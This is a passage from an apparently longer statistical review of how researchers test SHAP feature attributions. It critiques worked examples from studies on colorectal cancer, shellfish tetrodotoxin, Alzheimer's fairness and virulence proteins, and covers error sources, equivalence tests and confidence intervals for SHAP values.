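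Van de Wiel and colleagues tried both tests on a random forest that predicts relapse-free survival in colorectal cancer. They trained it on 676 patients and tested it on 169. The inputs were gene data, tumour stage, gender, age and the side of the tumour. The C-index, the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of relapse, fell only from 0.754 to 0.731 when the genes were left out. This small drop may understate how much genes matter, because they influence tumour stage, which can then stand in for them.

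Their remedy is the asymmetric Shapley value, which averages only over orders that respect a known direction of influence. With genes G, stage D and one other feature C, three of the six possible orders put G before D: GDC, GCD and CGD. Genes then receive the credit that they share with stage. Their contribution to the C-index rises from 0.130 with ordinary Shapley values to 0.173 with asymmetric ones, while that of stage falls from 0.091 to 0.062. The p-values change as well:

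| Feature | Likelihood ratio, ordinary | Likelihood ratio, asymmetric | Matching, ordinary | Matching, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Tumour stage | 0.0000002 | 0.000007 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Gender | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.031 | 0.23 |
| Age | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Tumour side | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Genes and stage are significant in every column. Gender is significant with ordinary Shapley values but not with asymmetric ones, although the model and patients are the same. With ordinary Shapley values, gender contributes 0.010 to the C-index, half as much as age, yet age is not significant. Van de Wiel and colleagues attribute this to the small spread of gender's SHAP values. P-values therefore should not be used to rank features by importance.

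They also used a Kruskal-Wallis test to compare the genes' SHAP values directly across the four tumour stages. The p-value was 0.0014 for ordinary SHAP values and 0.000000004 for asymmetric ones. They concluded that tumour stage is associated with changes in how the model relies on gene data, and warned against interpreting Shapley values causally without further assumptions.

### The usual procedure

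Most applied researchers use a simpler procedure, which marginal inference justifies if the subjects are independent:

1. Train the model and make no further changes to it.
2. Compute SHAP values for held-out subjects, with background data from the training set.
3. For a sequence model, reduce each subject's grid to one number per feature, such as the signed total over time.
4. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top few.
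5. Divide the subjects into groups and compare each feature's SHAP values between them, with a U test for two groups or a Kruskal-Wallis test followed by Dunn's test for more.
6. Correct the p-values for the number of tests.
7. Report an effect size with each p-value.

Selecting the top-ranked features does not by itself favour features that differ between groups by chance, because the ranking ignores which group each subject belongs to. Selecting features because their group means look different would introduce that bias.

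Many researchers first run a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether values follow a normal distribution, and then use a t-test if they do and a U test if they don't. With thousands of subjects, the Shapiro-Wilk test flags trivial departures from normality, and with ten it misses large ones. Its result also determines which question the researcher answers, because the t-test compares means while the U test concerns the probability of superiority. In a table of 20 features, some rows may therefore answer one question and some the other.

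Three corrections for multiple tests are common. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power by reducing the multiplier after each significant result. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *CEP-IP* (2025), a framework for single-cell gene data, uses Benjamini-Hochberg and reports Cliff's delta with cut-offs of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.47 for small, medium and large effects. These correspond to probabilities of superiority of 0.575, 0.665 and 0.735. The cut-offs are conventions, but they help readers judge the size of a difference, which a p-value doesn't measure.

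### CLE-SH and the alternative to testing

Without a test, researchers usually judge SHAP values by eye. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) surveyed PubMed papers from the first week of April 2024 that mentioned both SHAP and machine learning. Of the 33 papers the team could read, out of 38 found, 28 showed a summary plot of SHAP values. Only one applied statistics to the values, using principal component analysis to group patients rather than to check a result. Among papers that did not plot every feature, only 15% used a selection method to decide how many to show, and most chose a round number such as 10 or 20. A single week of biomedical papers is a small sample, but the survey supports testing SHAP values directly, because even an imperfect test would provide a check that most of these papers lacked.

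CLE-SH is a Python package that automates such checks. It takes a table of features and a table of SHAP values and produces a report in plain sentences. It determines how many features are important, tests whether each category's SHAP values differ from zero and from those of other categories, fits curves for continuous features and looks for interactions. According to the package's download page, PyPI's *CLE-SH* (2026), it was published in the journal IEEE Access on 16 January 2026, and version 1.0.0 was released on 28 January.

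To decide how many features are important, the package tests whether absolute SHAP values differ significantly between features with adjacent ranks. Kim and colleagues describe a paired t-test for normally distributed values and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test (U test) otherwise. The rank-sum test assumes two independent groups, but these values are paired because both features' values come from the same subjects.

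Ignoring the pairs can hide a consistent difference. Suppose six subjects have absolute SHAP values of 0.11, 0.21, 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.61 for one feature and 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 for the next. The first feature has the larger value in every subject, and the signed-rank test, which accounts for the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.03. The rank-sum test gives 0.70 because the values vary much more between subjects than between features. If subjects with large values for one feature tend to have small values for the other, ignoring the pairs can instead produce too many false positives.

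The interaction analysis has a related flaw. For a continuous feature, the package fits one curve per group, evaluates both curves at every feature value and tests the two sets of results against each other. These results are points on fitted curves rather than observations. Two nearly identical curves that differ by a small, constant amount would produce a tiny p-value in a paired test, however uncertain the curves were.

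Kim and colleagues tested the package on five biomedical datasets, using SHAP values pooled from five-fold cross-validation. The fixed-model argument does not cover values pooled this way. Kim and colleagues recommend the package for exploration rather than confirmation, and warn that negligible differences can be statistically significant in very large datasets.

### Toxins in Dutch shellfish

Tetrodotoxin is a nerve poison best known from pufferfish, and it can cause paralysis and respiratory failure. It has appeared in European shellfish since 2012, and the reasons remain unclear. To find out which conditions precede contamination, *Identifying environmental factors associated with tetrodotoxin contamination in bivalve mollusks* (Schoppema, van der Velden et al., 2026) trained an LSTM on records from the official Dutch monitoring programme and tested whether its SHAP values differed between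 contaminated and clean samples.

The programme took 3,143 samples from shellfish beds in the province of Zeeland between 2016 and 2023. When several samples came from the same subregion on the same day, the researchers kept only the one with the most toxin, which left 1,156. Of these, 75 counted as contaminated, meaning they exceeded the action limit of 22 micrograms per kilogram, above which the authorities move to weekly sampling.

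For each sample, the LSTM received 35 days of weather and water measurements, among them sunshine, solar radiation, water temperature, chloride and salinity. The weather data came from a single station, while the water data came from several stations and needed some filling in. Schoppema and colleagues split the samples by year:

| Years | Use | Contaminated samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | Training | 47 |
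| 2022 | Validation | 13 of 155 |
| 2023 | Test | 15 of 144 |

In the test year, the LSTM had an AUC of 0.93. With a threshold chosen on the validation data, it correctly classified 14 of the 15 contaminated samples and 81% of the clean ones. It outperformed a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost. The AUC was 0.94 for the higher legal limit of 44 micrograms, and 0.92 without a subregion whose water data came from its neighbours.

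The split by year suits the fixed-model argument, since no test sample influenced the model. But the samples may not be independent of one another, because contamination clusters in late spring and early summer.

The features with the largest global attributions were sunrise time, sun hours, sunset time, chloride, water temperature and solar radiation. Schoppema and colleagues compared the SHAP values of these six features between samples above and below the action limit. The differences had p-values below 0.05 for every feature except water temperature, which had a p-value of 0.10.

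The Methods section covers this test in one sentence, which identifies it as a Mann-Whitney U test. It does not specify the SHAP algorithm, the background data, how 35 daily values were reduced to one number, whether the values were signed, or whether the p-values were corrected for multiple testing. The values were likely signed, because the accompanying plot shows average SHAP values in which positive numbers push the prediction towards contamination. The most natural unit of analysis is the sample, which gives 15 values in one group and 129 in the other.

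On that assumption, the p-values translate into effect sizes. The smallest probability of superiority that reaches a given p-value is approximately

$$\theta = 0.5 + z\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a p-value of 0.05 and 1.645 for 0.10. With groups of 15 and 129, the square root is 0.079. A feature therefore needs a probability of superiority of about 0.655 to be significant, and a p-value of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.63. Temperature barely differs from a feature that just passed.

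The probability of superiority is an AUC, so it also measures how well each feature's SHAP values alone would identify contaminated samples. Temperature's SHAP values would have an AUC of about 0.63, compared with 0.93 for the whole model. With so few contaminated samples, a rough 95% confidence interval for temperature's AUC is 0.48 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

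Schoppema and colleagues interpret the result more strongly, writing that the non-significant relationship challenges a simple temperature-dependent model of contamination, although earlier studies had linked warm water to the toxin. A p-value of 0.10 from 15 contaminated samples cannot support that conclusion. They also describe the other features as significant for the model's prediction, but that is not the same as differing between groups. Temperature has one of the largest global attributions, so the model does use it.

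The five significant results also need caution. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, a feature would need a probability of superiority of about 0.71 to remain significant. The paper reports those p-values only as below 0.05, so readers cannot tell which features would pass. The unit of analysis also matters. If the test had treated each of the 35 daily values as an observation, a p-value of 0.10 would correspond to a probability of superiority of only 0.52.

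The study also explains the one contaminated sample that the LSTM missed. Its predicted probability of contamination was 0.21, compared with an average of 0.58. (A figure caption prints this probability as "p = 0.21", but it is not a p-value.) The missed sample's SHAP values differed from the averages for all contaminated samples on every feature except water temperature, while those of a correctly detected sample stayed close to the averages.

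Some divergence was inevitable. If 0.58 is the average for contaminated samples and the SHAP values are on the probability scale, the efficiency property requires the differences to sum to −0.37. The local explanation also shows that nearly every feature contributed to this gap, so a single faulty measurement is an unlikely cause. This is useful to an inspector who wants to know why a warning failed, and it needs no significance test.

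### When the finding is no difference

Some researchers hope to find that groups do not differ. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to identify undiagnosed patients equally well in four ethnic groups. The researchers used the health records of 97,403 patients in Los Angeles. These records show who has a diagnosis but not who is free of the disease, so the method treats undiagnosed patients as unlabelled rather than healthy. The final model is XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees.

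To check whether the model relied on the same features in every group, Tran and colleagues drew 100 unlabelled patients per group from one test set and computed exact SHAP values with Tree SHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models. They then used U tests with a Bonferroni correction to compare the absolute SHAP values of the 20 most important features between white patients and each of the other groups. Most differences were not significant. The exceptions were cancer screening, the length of the patient's record and a category of immunological findings.

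Tran and colleagues also compared the direction of the features' effects. Within each group they correlated the features' values with their SHAP values, then shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference in correlation could arise by chance. Compared with white patients, the p-values were 0.84 for African American, 0.43 for Latino and 0.20 for East Asian patients. They conclude that the groups did not vary meaningfully, "reinforcing the fairness" of the predictions.

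A non-significant result does not by itself show that a feature's SHAP values are the same in both groups. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a substantial one. With 100 patients in each group, a single U test reaches significance only when the observed probability of superiority is at least about 0.58. If the Bonferroni correction covered all 60 comparisons, that threshold would be about 0.64. A feature whose SHAP values are larger in one group in 60% of between-group pairs would then usually be judged equal.

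The Bonferroni correction makes this problem worse. It guards against claiming a difference that does not exist, which is the right precaution when researchers hope to find differences. If they hope to find none, a stricter correction or a smaller sample makes it easier to get the result they want.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the groups differ by enough to matter. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the range of differences too small to matter, such as a probability of superiority between 0.40 and 0.60. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis, and concludes that the groups are equivalent, only if a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range.

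With 100 patients per group, the interval extends about 0.067 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.52 gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.59, which is inside the margin. An estimate of 0.55 gives an interval from 0.48 to 0.62, which extends beyond it. For the second estimate, the ordinary U test shows no significant difference and the equivalence test does not show equivalence, so the sample is too small to decide.

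With 100 patients per group, the researcher could not show equivalence within a stricter margin of 0.45 to 0.55, because even an estimate of exactly 0.50 would have too wide an interval. If the groups did not differ, about 570 patients in each would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. An available test set contained roughly 565 unlabelled African American patients and 6,800 white ones, enough to raise that chance to about 98% for this pair of groups. Claiming that all 60 comparisons are equivalent requires no Bonferroni correction, because every comparison has to pass.

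For fairness, a margin on the difference in mean SHAP values may be easier to justify than one on ranks, because that difference translates directly into a difference in predictions. Whatever the scale, the researcher should fix the margin before seeing the data.

Tran and colleagues have better evidence of fairness elsewhere in the paper. The model detected between 77% and 81% of likely cases in each of the four groups. When they changed only the patients' recorded ethnicity, the detection rate changed by at most 3%. Both results measure the model's predictions for patients, whereas the U tests concern how it reaches those predictions.

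Another comparison in the study shows how the choice between signed and absolute SHAP values can affect a test's result. The researchers compared 215 diagnosed patients with 215 likely undiagnosed patients, whom they had selected because their features looked different. The absolute SHAP values for cancer screening did not differ significantly between the groups, but the share of patients with a positive value did (p < 0.001). Cancer screening mostly lowered the predictions for diagnosed patients, while it raised some predictions and lowered others for undiagnosed patients.

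### A test within a single protein

The fixed-model argument makes subjects independent, but a test requires independence between whatever units it counts. *DeepVIC* (Tsui, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that identifies virulence factors, proteins that help bacteria cause disease, and sorts them into 14 classes. A protein language model, a transformer trained on sequences of amino acids, converts each protein into a series of vectors, one per position. DeepVIC averages these vectors over the whole protein and adds features based on related proteins. Averaging removes the positions, so the SHAP values for the averaged vector belong to its abstract dimensions rather than to particular amino acids.

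Tsui and colleagues computed SHAP values with DeepSHAP, using 1,000 training sequences as background. For two proteins that probably help bacteria attach to mucus, they used Kruskal-Wallis tests to compare the values across the 14 output classes. They reported test statistics of 55.66 and 29.07, with p-values below 0.001 for both, but the usual chi-squared approximation for 14 classes gives a p-value of about 0.006 for the second.

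Each of these tests uses a single protein, so the observations are the SHAP values of its input features. Those features are not independent draws from a population, and the same features recur in all 14 classes, so their values are matched across classes. A larger input vector would supply more values and could lower the p-value even though the test still used one protein. The result describes how the network scored that protein and does not extend to other proteins of its kind.

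A simpler experiment in the same paper is more informative because it directly shows how much the model's output depends on the mucus-binding regions in each protein, without treating input features as independent observations. Masking those regions lowered one protein's predicted probability of being a virulence factor from 0.994 to 0.294 and the other's from 0.996 to 0.810.

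## The case for counting the error in SHAP values

The fixed-model argument treats a SHAP value as a reading from an instrument, but the value can also be seen as an estimate, because a different run of the algorithm, a different background dataset or a different training set would have produced a different number. On this view, the researcher must name the population quantity that the SHAP values estimate, then use a test that accounts for every source of error in the estimate.

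The error in a SHAP estimate depends on what it is meant to estimate, even if the estimate is the same number. Suppose a paper claims that temperature matters more in contaminated samples than in clean ones. The claim could be about the exact SHAP values of one trained model, measured against 100 particular background samples. It could be about the same model with the whole population as background. Or it could be about the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for every combination of feature values and which any trained model only approximates.

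### Three sources of error

Many SHAP algorithms draw coalitions or background samples at random, so two runs on the same subject give different attributions. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. If the algorithm makes fresh draws for each subject, a U test already accounts for the noise, because it adds to the spread within each group. But the noise makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the exact SHAP values are normally distributed in both groups, with means half a standard deviation apart. The probability of superiority is then 0.64, and noise with the same variance as the exact values within each group lowers it to 0.60. If the algorithm reuses its draws for every subject, part of the error is common to all of them, and testing more subjects does not average it out.

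Noise also biases absolute values upwards, even with fresh draws. If a feature's exact SHAP value is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the absolute values of the estimates average 0.016. The model can therefore appear to rely on the feature more in a group with noisier estimates.

All subjects also share the background. In a linear model, changing the background cannot affect a U test on signed values, but it can when features interact. For example, suppose the model is $f = x_1x_2$, and a typical sample is (1, 1) in group A and (1, −1) in group B. With the background (0, 0), the first feature's SHAP value is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. With the background (2, 0), these values become −0.5 and 0.5. A U test could give a tiny p-value with either background, but the group with the higher values would change.

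Whether the background adds error depends on why the researcher chose it. If a doctor wants to compare patients with a specific healthy group, that group is part of the question, so choosing it doesn't add error. If a researcher instead draws 100 training samples to represent the population, the SHAP values include sampling error. In a linear model, the average of a feature over those samples has a standard error of a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. How researchers represent a feature, such as age in years or in ten-year bands, can also add error, because few of them regard that choice as part of their question.

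Training on finite data adds a further error. Suppose a feature has no effect on the outcome but has higher values in group A. Its estimated coefficient in a linear model will rarely be exactly zero. One training set might give 0.1 and another −0.1. The feature's SHAP values are then higher in A under one model and lower in A under the other. The U test gives the same small p-value for both models because the ranks are reversed.

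A U test on one model's output accounts for the chance selection of test subjects and for draws that the algorithm makes afresh for each of them. It ignores shared draws, the background and the training data. Whether a researcher may ignore the last two depends on the claim:

| Claim | Random draws | Background | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model treats the groups differently, measured against this background | Error | Part of the question | Part of the question |
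| This model treats the groups differently, measured against the whole population | Error | Error | Part of the question |
| The feature matters more in one group, whatever model one trains | Error | Error | Error |

A researcher could estimate the error from the training data by training the model on several independent samples and recomputing the group difference on the same test subjects each time. Suppose the difference in mean SHAP values is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.015 from the choice of test subjects, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. If the difference also varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.03, the combined standard error is 0.034 and the p-value rises to 0.14. A researcher with only one training set can resample it instead. Resampling shows how much the models vary but misses any error they share, such as a tendency to underestimate strong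 effects.

### Why the mean signed value is zero

One seemingly natural null hypothesis is that a feature's mean signed SHAP value is zero in the population. For conditional SHAP, this hypothesis is true of every feature, however important. The conditional SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\bigl\{E[f(X) \mid X_{S \cup \{i\}} = x_{S \cup \{i\}}] - E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]\bigr\}$$

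where $w_S$ is the weight of coalition $S$ in the Shapley formula. Each term in the braces is the average prediction for samples that share some of $x$'s feature values. Averaging such a term over the whole population gives the overall average prediction, $E[f(X)]$, just as averaging class averages, weighted by class size, gives the average for a school. Both terms therefore have the same mean, their difference has a mean of zero, and

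$$E[\phi_i(X)] = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\bigl\{E[f(X)] - E[f(X)]\bigr\} = 0$$

Marginal SHAP has the same property if the samples and the background come from the same population. For one sample and one background sample, the Shapley formula averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can switch from the background values to the sample's values. If the two samples swap roles, the features go through the same changes in reverse, and every contribution changes sign. Across the population, each pair occurs equally often with the roles either way round, so the contributions cancel.

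A significant departure from zero is therefore either a false positive or a sign that the samples and the background differ. In a linear model, the mean signed value is the coefficient times the gap between the feature's average in the test samples and its average in the background. An ordinary one-sample test treats the background average as exact. With 500 test samples and 200 background samples from the same population, this test at the 5% level would reject the true null hypothesis about 29% of the time.

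Comparing two groups can still reveal a difference, because only the overall mean SHAP value has to be zero. If group A makes up 10% of the population and has a mean of 0.09, everyone else must have a mean of −0.01.

Wang, Chen and Giudici (2025), in *Group Shapley with Robust Significance Testing*, treat a set of related features as one player and test whether the mean signed values of several players are all zero. Their statistic is the sum of the squared means minus a term for the variance. They compare it with a chi-squared distribution, shifted and scaled to match the statistic's mean, variance and skewness. Unlike the classical Wald test, the method works even when there are more players than samples.

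In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, the test's false positive rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.9% at a nominal 5%. With 20 players, 50 normally distributed samples and few nonzero means, it detected them 61% of the time, compared with about 40% for two older tests. But Wang and colleagues drew the simulated values from distributions with means they chose, instead of computing them from a model. The simulations therefore include nonzero means that exact SHAP values cannot have when the baseline is their own population.

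The difficulty shows in Wang and colleagues' application, an XGBoost model that predicts how much of a bond's value investors recover after a default. The data have 2,094 observations and 98 features, and the features are sorted into 16 subgroups. The financial-statement subgroup would be insignificant if tested as a single player, because its values spread widely and symmetrically around zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the test's lower power when it combines the features, and recommend testing the subgroup's features jointly instead. But an important subgroup would also produce a wide, symmetric spread, and the joint test has the same problem because each feature's mean should be zero too. They use their own tree algorithm, whose values may not average exactly zero, but a nonzero mean caused by the algorithm would not measure importance either.

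A more informative null hypothesis is that the SHAP value is zero for every individual. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, test this for Shapley values that describe how patient characteristics help predict a treatment's effect. They combine the Shapley values of similar patients into a smooth curve, which is easier to estimate, and test whether the curve is zero everywhere. If a characteristic has positive values in young patients and negative values in old ones, the curve can show both, but they would cancel out in the overall mean.

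### Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

Absolute values cannot cancel, and their mean is the usual global attribution. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for

$$M_p = E|\phi(X)|^p$$

which is the mean absolute SHAP value for $p = 1$ and the mean squared value for $p = 2$. Here $\phi$ is the marginal SHAP value of the true regression function $\mu_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, with the whole population as background. The target therefore does not depend on any particular trained model.

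The simplest estimate comes from training a model, computing SHAP values for new subjects and averaging their absolute values or squares. This plug-in estimate inherits the model's errors. Suppose the outcome equals a single feature plus noise, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The true coefficient and the true mean squared SHAP value are both 1. A model that shrinks the coefficient to 0.9, as regularised models tend to do, has a mean squared SHAP value of 0.81. Testing more subjects only narrows the confidence interval around 0.81.

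Almost all of this error is first-order, meaning proportional to the model's error. This part is $2 \times 1 \times (-0.1) = -0.2$, and the square of the model's error adds back only 0.01. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Even for a simple model of the correct form, the error generally doesn't shrink that fast.

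Whitehouse and colleagues remove the first-order error with two correction terms. For two independent subjects with features $X$ and $X'$ and outcomes $Y$ and $Y'$, they compute

$$m = |\hat\phi(X)|^p + \hat\gamma(X)\bigl\{\hat\psi(X, X') - \hat\phi(X)\bigr\} + \hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y' - \hat\mu(X')\bigr\}$$

The hats mark estimates. The value $\hat\psi(X, X')$ is the model's attribution for $X$ with $X'$ as the only background sample. The middle term corrects any gap between such attributions and the estimated SHAP value $\hat\phi(X)$. The last term uses the gap between the second subject's outcome and the model's prediction $\hat\mu(X')$. The weights $\hat\gamma$ and $\hat\alpha$ convert these gaps into errors in $M_p$. For $p = 2$, $\hat\gamma$ estimates $2\phi$, the slope of $\phi^2$. The weight $\hat\alpha$ also depends on how common each combination of feature values is in the data.

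In the example, $\hat\phi(X)$ is $0.9X$ and both weights are 1.8 times the feature. The middle term averages zero because $\hat\phi$ matches the model's exact SHAP values. In the last term, the gap between outcome and prediction is $0.1X'$ plus noise, so the term averages $1.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The corrected estimate is 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99. The remaining error of 0.01 is the square of the model's error. Statisticians call a formula Neyman orthogonal when small errors in its estimated parts affect the result only through their squares and products.

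To compute the interval, the researcher estimates $\phi$, $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ on one part of the data and averages $m$ over all pairs of subjects in the other part, with each subject in both roles. The average is approximately normal in large samples, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it.

Absolute values need an extra step because the slope of $|\phi|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta = 30$, an absolute value of 0.1 becomes 0.0995, but 0.01 becomes 0.003. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but makes the curve bend more sharply at zero. If SHAP values are not too concentrated near zero, $\beta$ should grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but more slowly than $n^{1/2}$.

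The method requires independent observations, bounded outcomes and accurate estimates of all four functions. For the mean squared value, the error in the estimated SHAP values must fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so it must more than halve when the sample becomes 16 times as large. For the mean absolute value, the error must fall by nearly two thirds with the same increase in data, even with the best choice of $\beta$.

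Another condition is that marginal SHAP evaluates the model only on feature combinations that occur in the population. Sequence data can easily violate this. In the Dutch shellfish study, the date determines both sunrise and sunset, so a summer sunrise never occurs with a winter sunset. Marginal SHAP would nevertheless combine the two.

The interval also needs an adjustment when a feature has no effect. The feature's SHAP value is then zero for every sample, and the normal approximation fails because the variance it relies on is also zero. Setting a minimum for the estimated variance keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. Whitehouse and colleagues leave a general test of zero importance for future work.

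The intervals are derived for one population. A researcher could compare two groups by treating each as a population with its own regression function and background. If the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.30 in group A, with a standard error of 0.03, and 0.20 in group B, with a standard error of 0.04, the difference is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.198. Because each group has its own background, this comparison tests a different hypothesis from a U test on one model's SHAP values with a shared background.

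### How much SHAP values vary in practice

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2025) measured the noise from random sampling in explanations of neural networks on five datasets. Goldwasser and Hooker took 30 test inputs from each dataset, ran two SHAP algorithms 50 times on every input and tested which of the top ranks were reliable. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 records with 20 features, the test could not verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level.

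The test uses selective inference to account for the possibility that the top feature may rank first only because of noise. When the second-ranked feature is the hardest to rule out, the test is equivalent to a one-sided z-test at half the usual significance level. Suppose the top two features have SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.25, each estimated from 100 random draws with a standard error of 0.02. The gap is 1.77 standard errors of the difference, short of the required 1.96. About 123 draws per feature would be enough if the estimates stayed the same. Across 60 combinations of dataset, algorithm, significance level and type of test, the share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking never exceeded the nominal level for any input.

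Goldwasser and Hooker also describe two algorithms that keep sampling until they can verify the top features. StableSHAP makes new draws only for features whose order is still uncertain, and discards their old draws so that repeated testing does not raise the error rate. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its draws and uses a sequential test that remains valid whenever it stops. This test is more conservative, and it failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings. Neither algorithm compares groups, but a researcher could use either to check the ranking before selecting the top few features for U tests.

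The noise is negligible on other data. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran SHAP 50 times on each of 50 samples from four datasets. For a random forest, the attributions were practically identical across runs on the customer churn and diabetes data, but some features' attributions overlapped on the heart disease and mobile phone data.

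To measure the separation between two features, Conti and colleagues plot the distribution of each feature's attributions across runs, divide the area the two curves share by the total area they cover, and subtract the result from 1. They consider the top ranks stable if every pair of top-ranked features scores at least 0.9. For two normal distributions with equal spread, a score of 0.9 requires means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Extra runs do not make this threshold easier to reach, because the score depends on how much single runs vary. They warn that stability does not imply accuracy, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary numbers could get a perfect score.

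The representation of a feature can matter much more than random sampling. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Without retraining it, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band and recomputed the SHAP values of the same 120 people. As a measure of noise, Patel also reran Kernel SHAP on the original data with different random draws, which changed the SHAP value of age by a median of 0.00036. All six ways of dividing age into bands changed it by more, including these three:

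| Age bands | Median change in SHAP value | Multiple of the noise | Median change in age's share of total attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 5.2 percentage points |
| 5 of equal width | 0.0033 | 9 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.3 percentage points |

All six changes had p-values below 0.001 in signed-rank tests, even after a Holm correction, so the p-values do not separate a shift of five percentage points from one of 0.3. As Patel points out, significance is easy to reach here, because 120 paired values with a consistent direction are enough to detect a very small change. Whether the changes matter in practice depends on how people use the explanation. The top three features typically stayed the same, so someone who reads only the ranking would notice no difference, but someone who compares the size of age's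 contribution with that of occupation could reach a different conclusion with three bands.

The model's performance hardly changed. The bands altered the predicted class of at most 5.8% of the 120 people, and the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. SHAP values can therefore be sensitive to such choices even when the model predicts well.

Some of the change comes from giving the model different inputs and is not error. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, adding the bands is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with the replaced age, against a background with replaced ages. With three bands containing equal numbers of people, everyone in the top band, from 44 to 90, is assigned an age of 67. A 45-year-old then gets the explanation of someone 22 years older, while a 67-year-old's age stays the same. If two groups have different age profiles, the bands can change one group's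 SHAP values more than the other's.

Patel also trained a second forest on ages grouped into bands and computed SHAP values for its predictions for 60 people. Age's share of total attribution changed by a median of 2.0 percentage points, about twice the change from five bands with the original forest. The two forests had almost the same AUC. This suggests that retraining can also matter, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the new model from that of the bands.

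*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* gives more reassuring evidence for time series. It compares the eight ways of cutting a series into segments on five datasets with four classifiers, using either zeros or the average training series as background. To score an explanation, the researchers replaced the time points with the largest attributions and measured how much the prediction changed. In most cases, neither the segmentation method nor the background changed the score much. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and segments of equal length usually did as well as those from more elaborate methods.

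There were exceptions. For a neural network that classified stars from 4,767 brightness measurements each, the best segmentation depended on how the researchers replaced the time points. For a classifier of hand movements, one score was better with the zero background and another with the average. Explanations with similar scores can also have different SHAP values. They can identify the same important stretch of a series but assign it different amounts, which could change the result of a U test.

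### When the question is about one model

Supporters of direct testing can accept this evidence and still leave out the error from the training data if they ask only about a particular model, as a hospital about to use it would. Morzywołek and colleagues also distinguish measures of importance for a particular fitted model from measures that describe the process behind the data, and they study the latter.

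An auditor of a lending model needs to know how the model itself uses each feature, including whether it underuses one, so correcting the model's error would give the wrong answer. In the example with a shrunken coefficient, the corrected estimate of 0.99 describes the population accurately, but the model's own mean squared SHAP value is 0.81.

This reply does not cover the other two sources of error. Random draws add noise whatever question the researcher is asking, although running the algorithm for longer can reduce it. The auditor also has to justify the choice of background data and how the features are represented, since a different choice of either could reverse the difference between groups.

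The reply also limits what a researcher can conclude. The Dutch shellfish study aimed to identify environmental conditions associated with contamination in shellfish beds, not just to describe one LSTM. The training data included only 47 contaminated samples. Training the network on other years could have changed how much it relied on each of several related features, such as sunrise time, sun hours and solar radiation, and the U test's p-values do not include that uncertainty.

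## The case for testing the feature instead of its SHAP values

SHAP values describe a model's predictions rather than actual contamination, so they are only indirect evidence of which conditions accompany contamination in shellfish. Researchers have therefore developed tests of whether the feature itself matters, which use SHAP values only as supporting evidence or not at all.

A feature usually counts as mattering if it carries information about the outcome that the other features do not. The null hypothesis is that it carries none:

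$$H_0:\; Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $X_j$ is the feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. The null hypothesis of van de Wiel and colleagues has the same form but uses SHAP contributions in place of the features.

The conditional randomization test checks this directly. The researcher replaces the feature's values with random draws from its distribution given the other features, recalculates a statistic such as the model's error, and repeats this many times. If 2 of 99 replacements give an error at least as low as the real values, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The test works with any model, but the researcher must know how the feature depends on all the others, and learning that can be as hard as learning to predict the outcome.

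### Masking a feature: AICO

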